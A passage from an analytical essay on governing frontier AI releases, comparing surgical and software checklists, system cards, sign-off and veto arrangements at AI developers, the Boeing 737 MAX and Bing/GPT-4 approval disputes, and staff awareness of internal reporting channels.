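The last possibility is that the first study's design exaggerated the benefit. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues addressed this in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a randomized trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. Deaths fell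 from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, criticizes the Norwegian trial for leaving out the quarter of operations in which teams had not fully used the checklist. This exaggerates the benefit only slightly, since complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points with those operations included. A bigger concern is that orthopedic surgery rose from 33% of procedures before the change to 55% after it. The benefit remained after statistical adjustment for this shift, though such adjustments are never perfect.

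| Where | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries (Haynes and colleagues) | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Norway (Haugen and colleagues) | Specialties in random order | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| South Carolina | 14 volunteers against 44 others | 3.38% to 2.84% | Not given |

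The surgical checklist probably prevents some complications when teams really carry it out, but its effect on deaths is uncertain. Ontario's mandate seems to have mainly produced reports of completion. If an AI company announced 100% completion of its release checklist, that figure, like those from Ontario's hospitals, would not show whether teams had really carried out the checks.

### From a memo to a bug bar at Microsoft

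Microsoft enforced its software checklist more strictly than most hospitals enforced theirs. In January 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through flaws in the company's products, Bill Gates told employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features. The memo set no specific requirement that an engineer's work could fail. Within weeks, the Windows division stopped writing features while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

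In 2004 Microsoft followed this temporary campaign with a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it made mandatory for most of its products. The process assigned tasks to each phase of a project. Engineers took regular training. During design, they wrote a threat model for the product. While coding, they avoided a list of banned functions and ran tools that searched for common mistakes. During testing, they fed the program malformed input to see whether it broke.

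Near the start, each project also set a "bug bar", a table that sorts security flaws by severity and lists which ones the team must fix before shipping. A typical bar allows no known flaw rated critical or important. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a stranger can take over a computer by sending it a certain message over the internet. The table already rates that kind of flaw as critical, so the team can't argue about its severity as the deadline nears. Microsoft advised teams never to relax the bar once they had set it.

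Before release, a security adviser conducted a final security review, comparing the threat models, tool results and any exceptions with the bar. A product could pass, pass with exceptions that the team would fix later, or fail. If it failed, the team had to fix the problems or take the dispute to senior executives.

Microsoft's own figures suggest this worked. In their first year on the market, Windows XP had 119 disclosed vulnerabilities and Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the full process, had 66. For the database SQL Server, the count over three years fell from 34 in the 2000 version to 3 in the 2005 version.

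These comparisons have the same weakness as the eight-hospital comparison, because no version of Vista was built without the process. They also cover only flaws that someone found and disclosed. More people were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2001, which would make Vista look worse, but fewer people used Vista in its first year, which may have made it a less attractive target. Engineers had also rewritten much of the system. The drop for SQL Server is too large to dismiss easily, but nobody can say which tasks mattered.

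A good record on one checklist doesn't protect a company from dangers the checklist leaves out. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and in 2024 judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Reviewing a product's code for flaws would not have shown that the company was guarding its keys badly.

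### Fairness checklists and the people who would use them

A bug bar works because engineers can usually agree on what a flaw lets an attacker do. They agree much less about whether a model treats people fairly. To study whether a checklist could help, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed one in 2020 with 48 people who worked on AI products at 12 technology companies.

Many of these practitioners said individuals took on fairness work by themselves, often losing some standing with colleagues who wanted to ship. They thought a checklist could make the work official, so that the person who raised a problem would be following the process and not holding up the team. They also worried that colleagues would reduce a hard question to a yes or no, tick it and move on, so they wanted items that started a discussion. They wanted those discussions early, since a team that first considers fairness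 on launch day can do little except delay. The resulting checklist covers a product from the first idea to its upkeep after launch, and teams are meant to adapt it. Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether it made any product fairer.

The sociologist Charles Bosk has the same worry about checklists in hospitals. In Penn Arts & Sciences' *Reality Check for Checklists*, he welcomes anything that gets people talking about how they work, objects to anything that makes the work mechanical, and concludes that checklists "could go either way."

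More recent evidence suggests that reminding developers of the dangers would achieve little. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 and surveyed 86 people who build software on top of existing AI models. Most already knew a good deal about how the models could fail. Their precautions were weakest when they were preparing a project and choosing a model, and they complained of having little concrete guidance. Gao and colleagues recommend a practical checklist with specific actions.

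The surgical checklist combines questions that have definite answers, such as "Does the patient have a known allergy?", with items meant to prompt discussion, such as the surgeon's account of the critical steps. A release checklist for a model could do the same. The team might confirm that every required test has a current result for these weights, and each evaluation lead might name the result they trust least, which is hard to do by ticking a box.

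### System cards as release conditions

System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, are the closest thing to a public release checklist for AI. They grew out of "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short documents with nine standard headings, such as intended use and evaluation data. Cards for frontier models are now much longer, and each developer chooses its own headings.

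OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes answers to many of the questions a release checklist should contain. The answers are most complete for biology, and the card omits the pass marks for cyberattacks and AI research.

Gaps like these are easy to miss in a long document when its author chooses what to include. On a fixed list, a missing answer leaves a visible blank. Developers could keep their long cards and add a front page with the same items each time, including the date of each test, the version tested and "not done" for any test that was not run. Readers could then easily see when a test had been dropped since the previous model.

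A card can act as a release condition only if it has to exist before the release. In 2025 several did not.

| Model | First available | Card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

A model card that is published late doesn't prove that testing was late. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before making it available, and had not yet published a card because the release was experimental. OpenAI said it gave GPT-4.1 no card because it was not a frontier model. Critics alleged that some of these delays broke public promises, but both explanations also point to a practical weakness, which is that the companies decided for themselves which launches counted as a "release" of a "frontier"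 model and so came with a card. A surgical team can't choose when its checklist applies in this way, because everyone can see when the surgeon is about to cut. The closest equivalent for a model is when someone outside the company can first use it, whatever the company calls that stage.

People who write the card before launch also have more reason to ask for a missing test when they can't fill in a section, because three weeks after launch they would be describing a decision that nobody is likely to reverse.

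### What gets a checklist used

One children's hospital raised its use of the surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years (ECRI, 2014). At first, people expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had specified the surgeon's role. Staff then adapted the list to the hospital, clarified what each item meant and standardized how teams went through it. An AI release checklist that includes "safety evaluations complete" but names nobody responsible for that item is likely to have the same problem.

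The British teams probably neglected the final pause because of its timing. Hardly anyone attempted it in any specialty, which suggests that it didn't fit the way operations end. AI developers are likely to neglect checks scheduled for after a launch in the same way, because by then the team has moved on to the next model. It is safer to make an important follow-up check a condition of the next release.

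The attitude of senior people also matters. PSNet's summary links fuller use of the checklist to surgeons who believed in it and to better leadership and communication. In Britain, the share of operations in which teams attempted the pause before the incision ranged from 42% to 100% between hospitals but hardly differed between specialties. The checklist was much the same everywhere, so the difference probably came from how each hospital ran its operating rooms. These are correlations, and teams that already work well together may find a checklist easy to use.

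It is hard to tell from a completed form whether a team used the checklist or just ticked the boxes. The "no" answers are more informative, and a team that goes ten releases without recording one deserves a closer look. Watching the team work through the checklist is better still. Hospitals can do this for only a sample of their operations, but a frontier developer releases few enough models that someone from outside the release team could sit in every time.

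## Sign-off and who can refuse a release

After the tests and the checklist are complete, a named person or body must decide whether to release the model. Sign-off is their recorded approval, and work may not proceed without it. It works as a gate only if the approver can refuse in practice. An approver whose manager wants the release, or who first sees the evidence on launch day, may have the right to refuse but never use it.

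METR found accountability arrangements in ten of twelve safety frameworks in March 2025, and later in all of them. These arrangements differ greatly, as the three best-known frameworks show.

### Three approval chains

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Not named |
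| Advises | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule | Board and Trust must approve in one special case | Board | Not stated |
| What the board sees | The report, the decision and the internal feedback, after approval | The process, and any reports its safety committee asks for | Some directors sit on a council with senior managers |

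At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. But the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model, and leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them.

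OpenAI also lets leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This stops a committee from blocking a release by failing to meet. But because a release doesn't have to wait for the group's answer, the group's advice is not a gate in the strict sense. The board can reverse a decision but doesn't have to vote on it first.

It is also unclear who now prepares OpenAI's reports, because the company denies dissolving its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. This matters because the advisory group mostly judges evidence that others gather.

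Anthropic's procedure doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, so it's unclear whether the officer can veto a release or only advise on it. The officer also helps write and carry out the policy, so they sometimes have to judge the results of their own earlier choices.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback along with the decision, so they can read objections that the final report may have softened. They must approve the decision in advance only if the argument about other companies' models plays a "major role" in it. The policy doesn't specify who determines whether it does, but it would presumably be the two people whose decision is final when advance approval isn't required.

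Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the firmest rule about when approval must happen but is the vaguest about who gives it. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, an external release takes place "only after" the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. The rule also applies to high-risk internal use for thresholds that concern AI research or escaping human control, but not for those that concern misuse, such as help with weapons. The framework's one paragraph on governance names no person or committee.

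Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. Readers can't tell who sits on the forum, or whether a senior manager can reverse its decision. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April update as an overall improvement to the framework, but the governance section as thin and external accountability as limited.

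### A veto over training runs

OpenAI has proposed a much stronger form of sign-off for training than it has for release. Under its September 2026 guidelines, a team must write a safety case before a frontier training run. A colleague who didn't help write it then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. 卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

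The safety case then goes to several senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists them as the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, as 卜 reports, and auditors get enough access to check them.

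OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into practice. If they stay in place, the head of safety will be able to stop a training run without anyone else's approval, but will only advise on whether to release the finished model. This makes some sense because a misbehaving model can do harm during training, before any release decision. But the public would probably expect the stronger power to apply to the release.

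The dissent report may turn out to be more useful than the vetoes. Approvers usually read a document written by people who want approval, and few of them have time to find what it leaves out. Whether the report works will depend on who writes it, since a junior member of the training team whose next project depends on the run has little reason to be thorough.

### How an approver stops being independent

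The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of approvers who had formal authority but too little independence to use it. American law makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for certifying airliners, but the agency has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, some engineers on Boeing's payroll approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose these engineers and they reported to its managers, whereas under the older system the FAA had chosen them and they had reported to FAA staff.

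The FAA delegated more work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency at first gave Boeing 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to handle. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91. The responsible FAA office had about 45 people to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing engineers with delegated powers.

Boeing originally let MCAS, the flight-control software behind the two crashes, move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew about these changes, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not.

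A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had not passed important information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several engineers who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the session, but none of them told the agency.

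In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated engineers who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure can discourage engineers from raising some objections even when they keep all their formal authority.

Some official inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. Its view was reasonable, because the FAA can't employ enough specialists to check a whole airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for its maker. Even a fully independent engineer would have missed the problem without hearing about the simulator session.

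Congress kept delegation but tried to restore the approvers' independence. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each newly delegated engineer individually, and bars their managers from interfering with the engineers' work or keeping them from talking to the agency. An organization chart seldom shows who selects an approver or whom the approver can contact.

This problem is harder for AI developers. Boeing's engineers at least formally represented an outside agency, but an AI company's safety reviewers represent only the company, so their independence has to come from the board or from rules that the chief executive can't change alone. An advisory group that leadership appoints each year is therefore weakly protected, even if its current members are willing to object.

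### The release board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, which was meant to review powerful new models for major risks before either company released them. Many critics want a safety board to do this job. Former insiders and journalists are the main sources on the board's early record, and parts of that record are disputed.

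In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which neither company had released. He had heard that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

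Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It maintained that approval came later.

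OpenAI's own directors had found out about the Indian test by accident. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey recounts that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The meeting had lasted about six hours, and nobody had mentioned the test.

The dispute over GPT-4's features dates from the same winter. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go to the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

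Toner later said publicly that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Bret Taylor became OpenAI's chair after Altman returned. Responding for the company, Taylor cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. His response addresses the directors' motives, but not whether Altman misled them about the approvals or was himself mistaken.

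Even on the most charitable reading, the gate was badly built. Microsoft could run the model on its own servers, so it was technically able to release the model without the board's approval. For GPT-4 Turbo, people who wanted the release were also discussing whether it needed a review. The directors had no register of approvals, so finding out whether three features had been approved depended on one director insisting on seeing the paperwork.

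If Kokotajlo is right about what followed, Microsoft also faced no consequences for the bypass. In their study of buybacks, Westphal and Zajac found that this kind of precedent was associated with weaker follow-through.

### Surveys that count against outside approval

The largest body of evidence on approval in software suggests that not every release needs an independent board. It comes from DORA, a research program that Google now owns, which has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade about how their teams work and how well they deliver. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analyzed about 23,000 survey responses.

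Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, took longer to get changes to users, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams'. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work did better, and so did teams with no approval process. In DORA's 2019 survey, organizations that required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The researchers also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

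Their preferred explanation is that a board far from the work can't understand a complicated change from a short summary. Waiting for its approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, which makes faults harder to find. Both problems could easily affect an AI developer, for example one whose release committee works like a change advisory board and sees a model for an hour, two days before launch.

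These are correlations from people's reports about their own teams, and an organization may have set up a board because it had a history of failures. The larger problem is that the surveys measure failures that are common and usually reversible. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service or needs a quick repair.

If outside approval halved the share of failed changes from 20% to 10%, a comparison of about 200 changes with approval and 200 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it halved the chance of a disaster from one release in 1,000 to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 releases in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. An approval board could therefore be well worth having even if DORA's data showed no benefit.

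Banks are a closer comparison, because their worst losses are rare and very large. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American banks, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had lower extreme risk and fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so this doesn't prove that the officers prevented losses. But the result suggests that we shouldn't rely on DORA's finding alone for severe risks.

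A developer could act on both findings by using peer review and automatic checks for small updates and reserving formal sign-off for new models and major changes in access. Someone other than the release team should decide which releases count as major, as the argument over GPT-4 Turbo shows.

### What sign-off software can record

Ordinary deployment tools already support most of what a release sign-off needs, but their defaults can mislead. On GitHub, a team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers for a deployment, but the deployment proceeds as soon as one of them approves. A company that lists its safety, security and legal leads may think all three must agree, when any one of them can approve the release alone. To require all three approvals, the company has to build three separate steps.

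GitHub lets the person who started a deployment approve it unless someone turns this off. An approval request that nobody answers within 30 days fails, which is the right default for a dangerous model. A team can also have GitHub cancel earlier approvals whenever the code changes, so that nobody ships a version that reviewers haven't approved. An approval for a model should likewise lapse when the model changes, along with the test records behind it.

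Two-person rules guard against a single careless or compromised employee. OpenAI calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure if a model has reached its High level. Such a rule gives less protection than it seems to if the second approver sees that the first has already approved. Hiding each decision until both people have decided takes almost no effort.

Suppose a company plans a release for Thursday. On Monday the release page opens to three approvers: the evaluation lead, the security lead and the executive responsible for the product. The top of the page shows the results closest to their pass marks, all changes since the last approved model, and the dissent report. The security lead approves. The evaluation lead notices that one cyberattack test ran on an older checkpoint, refuses to approve the release, and types a sentence explaining why.

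The executive can't turn that refusal into an approval. The only button available sends the case to the board's safety committee, with the refusal attached. The team would rather not escalate, so it repeats the test overnight, and the evaluation lead approves on Tuesday. The first refusal stays in the log. At the end of the year, a director can check the log to see how often anyone refused, who overruled them, and whether some approvers regularly approved within a minute of opening the page.

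With such a log, Toner could have checked the three features without asking Altman or anyone else. OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, subject to limits on sensitive information. These summaries are useful, but directors should be able to see the refusals without first knowing to ask about them.

### A veto for safety staff or a responsible executive

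The argument for giving safety staff a veto is that the people who run a company gain from a release immediately, while most of the harm from a bad one would fall on others and might never happen. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of OpenAI's policy, proposed requiring four groups to sign off on a risky deployment and giving each group an emergency stop button. It contrasted this with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it.

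A veto can also change how a team works when nobody uses it. A team that knows the head of safety can refuse a release has a reason to ask in the first month what would lead to a refusal. It can more easily put off consulting an adviser whom the chief executive can overrule.

But safety staff may refuse too often, because they get much more blame for a dangerous release than for a delay. Delay can also do harm, for instance when a model would help defenders repair software before attackers exploit it. Executives may also stop thinking about the danger themselves once someone else is responsible for refusing releases.

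The trade-off between stopping dangerous releases and blocking sound ones depends on how many people hold a veto and how good their judgment is. Suppose each reviewer objects to 60% of dangerous releases and, by mistake, to 5% of sound ones. If one reviewer decides, the company stops 60% of dangerous releases and blocks 5% of sound ones. If three reviewers each hold a veto and judge independently, the chance that all three miss a dangerous release is 0.4³, or about 6%, so the company stops about 94% of dangerous releases. But it also blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of sound ones.

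Over 50 releases, the two extra vetoes block an average of about 4.5 more sound releases and 0.33 more dangerous ones, or roughly 14 needless delays for each additional dangerous release stopped. Almost anyone would accept those delays for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, but nobody would for one that might write rude emails. The calculation overstates the benefit of the extra vetoes, because reviewers who read the same report will tend to miss the same danger.

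The alternative is to make one executive clearly responsible. That person can weigh the benefits of a release as well as its risks, and can't shift the blame to a committee. American law has similarly required chief executives to certify company accounts personally since 2002. OpenAI's plan to count safety in the performance reviews of those who lead training runs follows the same idea.

Personal responsibility works poorly for rare disasters, however. An executive who approves ten releases, each with a 1% chance of a serious incident, has about a 90% chance of a clean record. That executive will usually do well in annual reviews, while a more cautious colleague will look slow. No later penalty could match the harm of a catastrophe. Performance reviews could work here only if reviewers judged each decision by what was known when it was made, which would require a record of the evidence and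 the objections.

A company can hold an executive responsible for a release and still let the head of safety refuse it, with only the board able to overturn the refusal, and only in writing. But a chief executive who can't overrule the head of safety may still be able to replace them. The Basel Committee's 2015 international guidance for banks addresses this by having the board approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer and the bank disclose it publicly. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives comparable protection to the people who sign off on its models.

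## Whether staff know the policy and who carries it into teams

The head of safety can refuse a release only if they hear about the problem, and the first person to notice it may be an engineer who has never worked on safety policy. Suppose an engineer tidying a storage folder sees that a cyberattack test ran on an older checkpoint than the one about to ship. To act on this, the engineer has to know that the company has a policy on such tests, recognize that an outdated checkpoint falls under it, and know whom to tell. If the engineer lacks any of this knowledge, the model can ship in breach of the policy without anyone having decided to break it. A record that everyone has completed a training course is weak evidence that staff know the policy exists, and it doesn't show that they can recognize a breach or know whom to tell.

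### What hospital surveys found

Hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses, but staff don't always know how. Arhin, Henneh and colleagues (2026), in *Medication error reporting in Ghana*, surveyed 2,078 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at five teaching hospitals. About 63% knew that a reporting system existed, 47% knew how to get the form, and 30% had ever filled one in. Most (86%) counted a wrong dose as a medication error, but only 44% counted a drug shortage. Some of the others may have disagreed with the questionnaire's definition, but people don't report events they don't consider errors.

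*Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) asked 5,810 doctors in their first two years of training what kept them from reporting incidents.

| Barrier | Doctors who had reported nothing in the past year | Doctors who had reported at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Don't know which incidents to report | 39% | 25% |
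| Don't know the procedure | 29% | 6% |
| Reporting takes time | 39% | 52% |

Almost everyone who had filed a report knew the procedure, but a quarter of them were still unsure what to report. People seem to learn how to use a form through practice much better than they learn when to use it, although doctors who already knew the procedure were probably also more likely to report.

A review of such research, *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, counted 84 mentions of missing knowledge or skills as a barrier. Of these, 36 concerned unclear reporting, 31 concerned uncertainty about what counts as an incident, and only four concerned lack of awareness. These are mentions in studies, not numbers of people, and in Ghana more than a third of staff didn't know the system existed. Still, lack of awareness is probably the smaller problem for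 a company that responds to low reporting with posters about its hotline.

Staff at an AI company will probably find it harder than hospital staff to recognize a case their policy covers, because the rules are newer and vaguer. The Anthropic testers who replaced a set of placeholder tasks knew the policy well and still had trouble with an ambiguous passage. Examples would help staff more than another copy of the policy, and the four shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024 would be good ones to use.

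### One employee's search for the form

In a public online discussion, an Anthropic employee described looking for the company's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. They remembered that it existed and guessed that it had a short internal link, but couldn't recall the link's name. After considering "reports" and "violations", they searched the links beginning with "rsp-" and found "rsp-noncompliance". It led to a two-page document on what the channel covers and how to use it, and from there to the reporting form. The employee also added alternative names for the link, which should help the next person find it.

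The account suggests that the channel was findable, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one person, who knew enough to answer questions about the policy in public and to search for its initials. A contractor in their second week might not know that much. The employee also started from an imaginary concern, so they didn't have to recognize a real one. In practice, they would have posted the concern in a workplace chat channel, where colleagues occasionally asked "just wanted to check" questions. If most staff do the same, the number of formal reports is a poor measure of how often people speak up.

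Any developer could replace this anecdote with a measurement in an afternoon by picking 20 employees at random, describing a few incidents to each, and asking which incidents the policy covers and where they would report them. Some incidents should fall outside the policy so that nobody can do well by always answering yes. If all 20 employees passed, the company could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of its staff would fail. The same arithmetic applies when a model fails every trial of a dangerous task.

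### The missing numbers from AI labs

No AI company publishes evidence on whether its training has taught staff how to report a concern, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative. The group interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that "a large share" didn't know of or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training, which would give a nervous employee a reason to skip it.

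The page gives no sample size, question wording or percentages. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a whistleblowing group, and this one was campaigning for companies to publish their policies. The interviews show that some staff don't know the system, but the share could be a small minority or most of them.

AIWI has also opened a survey, developed with Coventry University, to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. To keep out impostors, it includes questions about trivial details only an insider would know. Respondents volunteer and can leave any question blank, including the name of their employer, so the survey can't produce a reliable rate for any one company. The listed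 topics don't include whether staff know what their company's safety framework requires of them.

Asking the companies instead of their staff avoids the sampling problem but doesn't show whether staff know the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) recorded which reporting channels each company offers and whether former employees and contractors face limits on using them. A company could truthfully report that it offers every channel with no such limits, even if hardly any of its staff had heard of the channels.

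Publishing a policy may help staff as well as outsiders, because employees can read it without asking anyone for a copy. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was about to publish its own when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared in late 2025. In that article, Karl Koch, the founder of a whistleblower group, argued that publication shows staff they have internal options. He also said one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign. The letter is unlikely to have encouraged that company's staff to ask questions.

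*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the Californian and EU rules for staff who want to know what the law requires of their employer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, includes a measure to promote a healthy risk culture. According to a summary of the code by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, one sign of such a culture is that people use an internal reporting channel and their reports get a proper response. A company would need figures on its own staff to show that this happens.

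### Carrying a policy by persuasion

Most engineers learn about a policy from a colleague whose job is to promote it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former staff who promote AI ethics inside technology companies. They found that policies, practices and outcomes were disconnected from one another. They called the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because the staff had to win support for changes they couldn't order.

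Few colleagues openly opposed the ethics team. Product teams were mostly friendly, but they had launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness check would need. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection meant delay. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it interfered with a launch.

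Some people at these companies didn't know the ethics staff existed. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is too small and informal to give a rate, but it suggests that lack of awareness was sometimes the problem. A director they interviewed knew about his company's fairness team but had never seen a need to consult it. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

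The tactics that worked also had drawbacks. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This may get one problem fixed, but the team never learns that a policy covers it, so it may miss the next case. Other interviewees focused on curious teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the policy reached the teams that needed it least.

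In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) further explain why teams had so little reason to cooperate. They interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered their time, and 14 worked on their projects alone. One described facing the question "Whose job is this?" Companies measured product teams by clicks, new users and customers lost, so people doing responsible-AI work had to express its value in those terms or go without credit. Many volunteers couldn't work out how to fit this work into their performance reviews.

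Persuasion sometimes led to more durable arrangements. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model nearing release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. Similarly, employees at the government agency who believed in a hollow policy gradually put it into practice. However, some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organizations within a year.

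Both studies rely mainly on people who do this work, who may see more obstruction than their colleagues do. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Both studies also predate most safety frameworks and deal largely with fairness, which is harder to turn into a pass mark than a model's hacking ability. Engineers kept asking the ethics staff whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and there was often no answer. Frontier developers now have named officers and some numerical thresholds, so their safety staff probably start from a stronger position.

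Frontier developers still share the problem of frequent reorganizations. One intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. People who work by persuasion lose most of their influence when the colleagues they have persuaded move. The reported changes to safety teams at OpenAI and Google in 2026 could have had this effect.

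A few interviewees worked at companies where every project began with a mandatory impact assessment, and a committee had to review and approve any "sensitive use" it identified. The research on diversity programs found that training alone changes little, but a compulsory form makes people consider a question they wouldn't have thought to ask. It also spares the ethics staff some personal risk. One man started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up. Several interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalized groups faced more of this pressure.

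### When the engineers are AI agents

AI agents now do much of the engineering that safety policies govern. A company can easily make every agent aware of the policy by including the full text in its instructions. It is harder to ensure that some agent takes responsibility for addressing a breach.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents, which had no direct contact with one another. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient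 to $1,000 or less.

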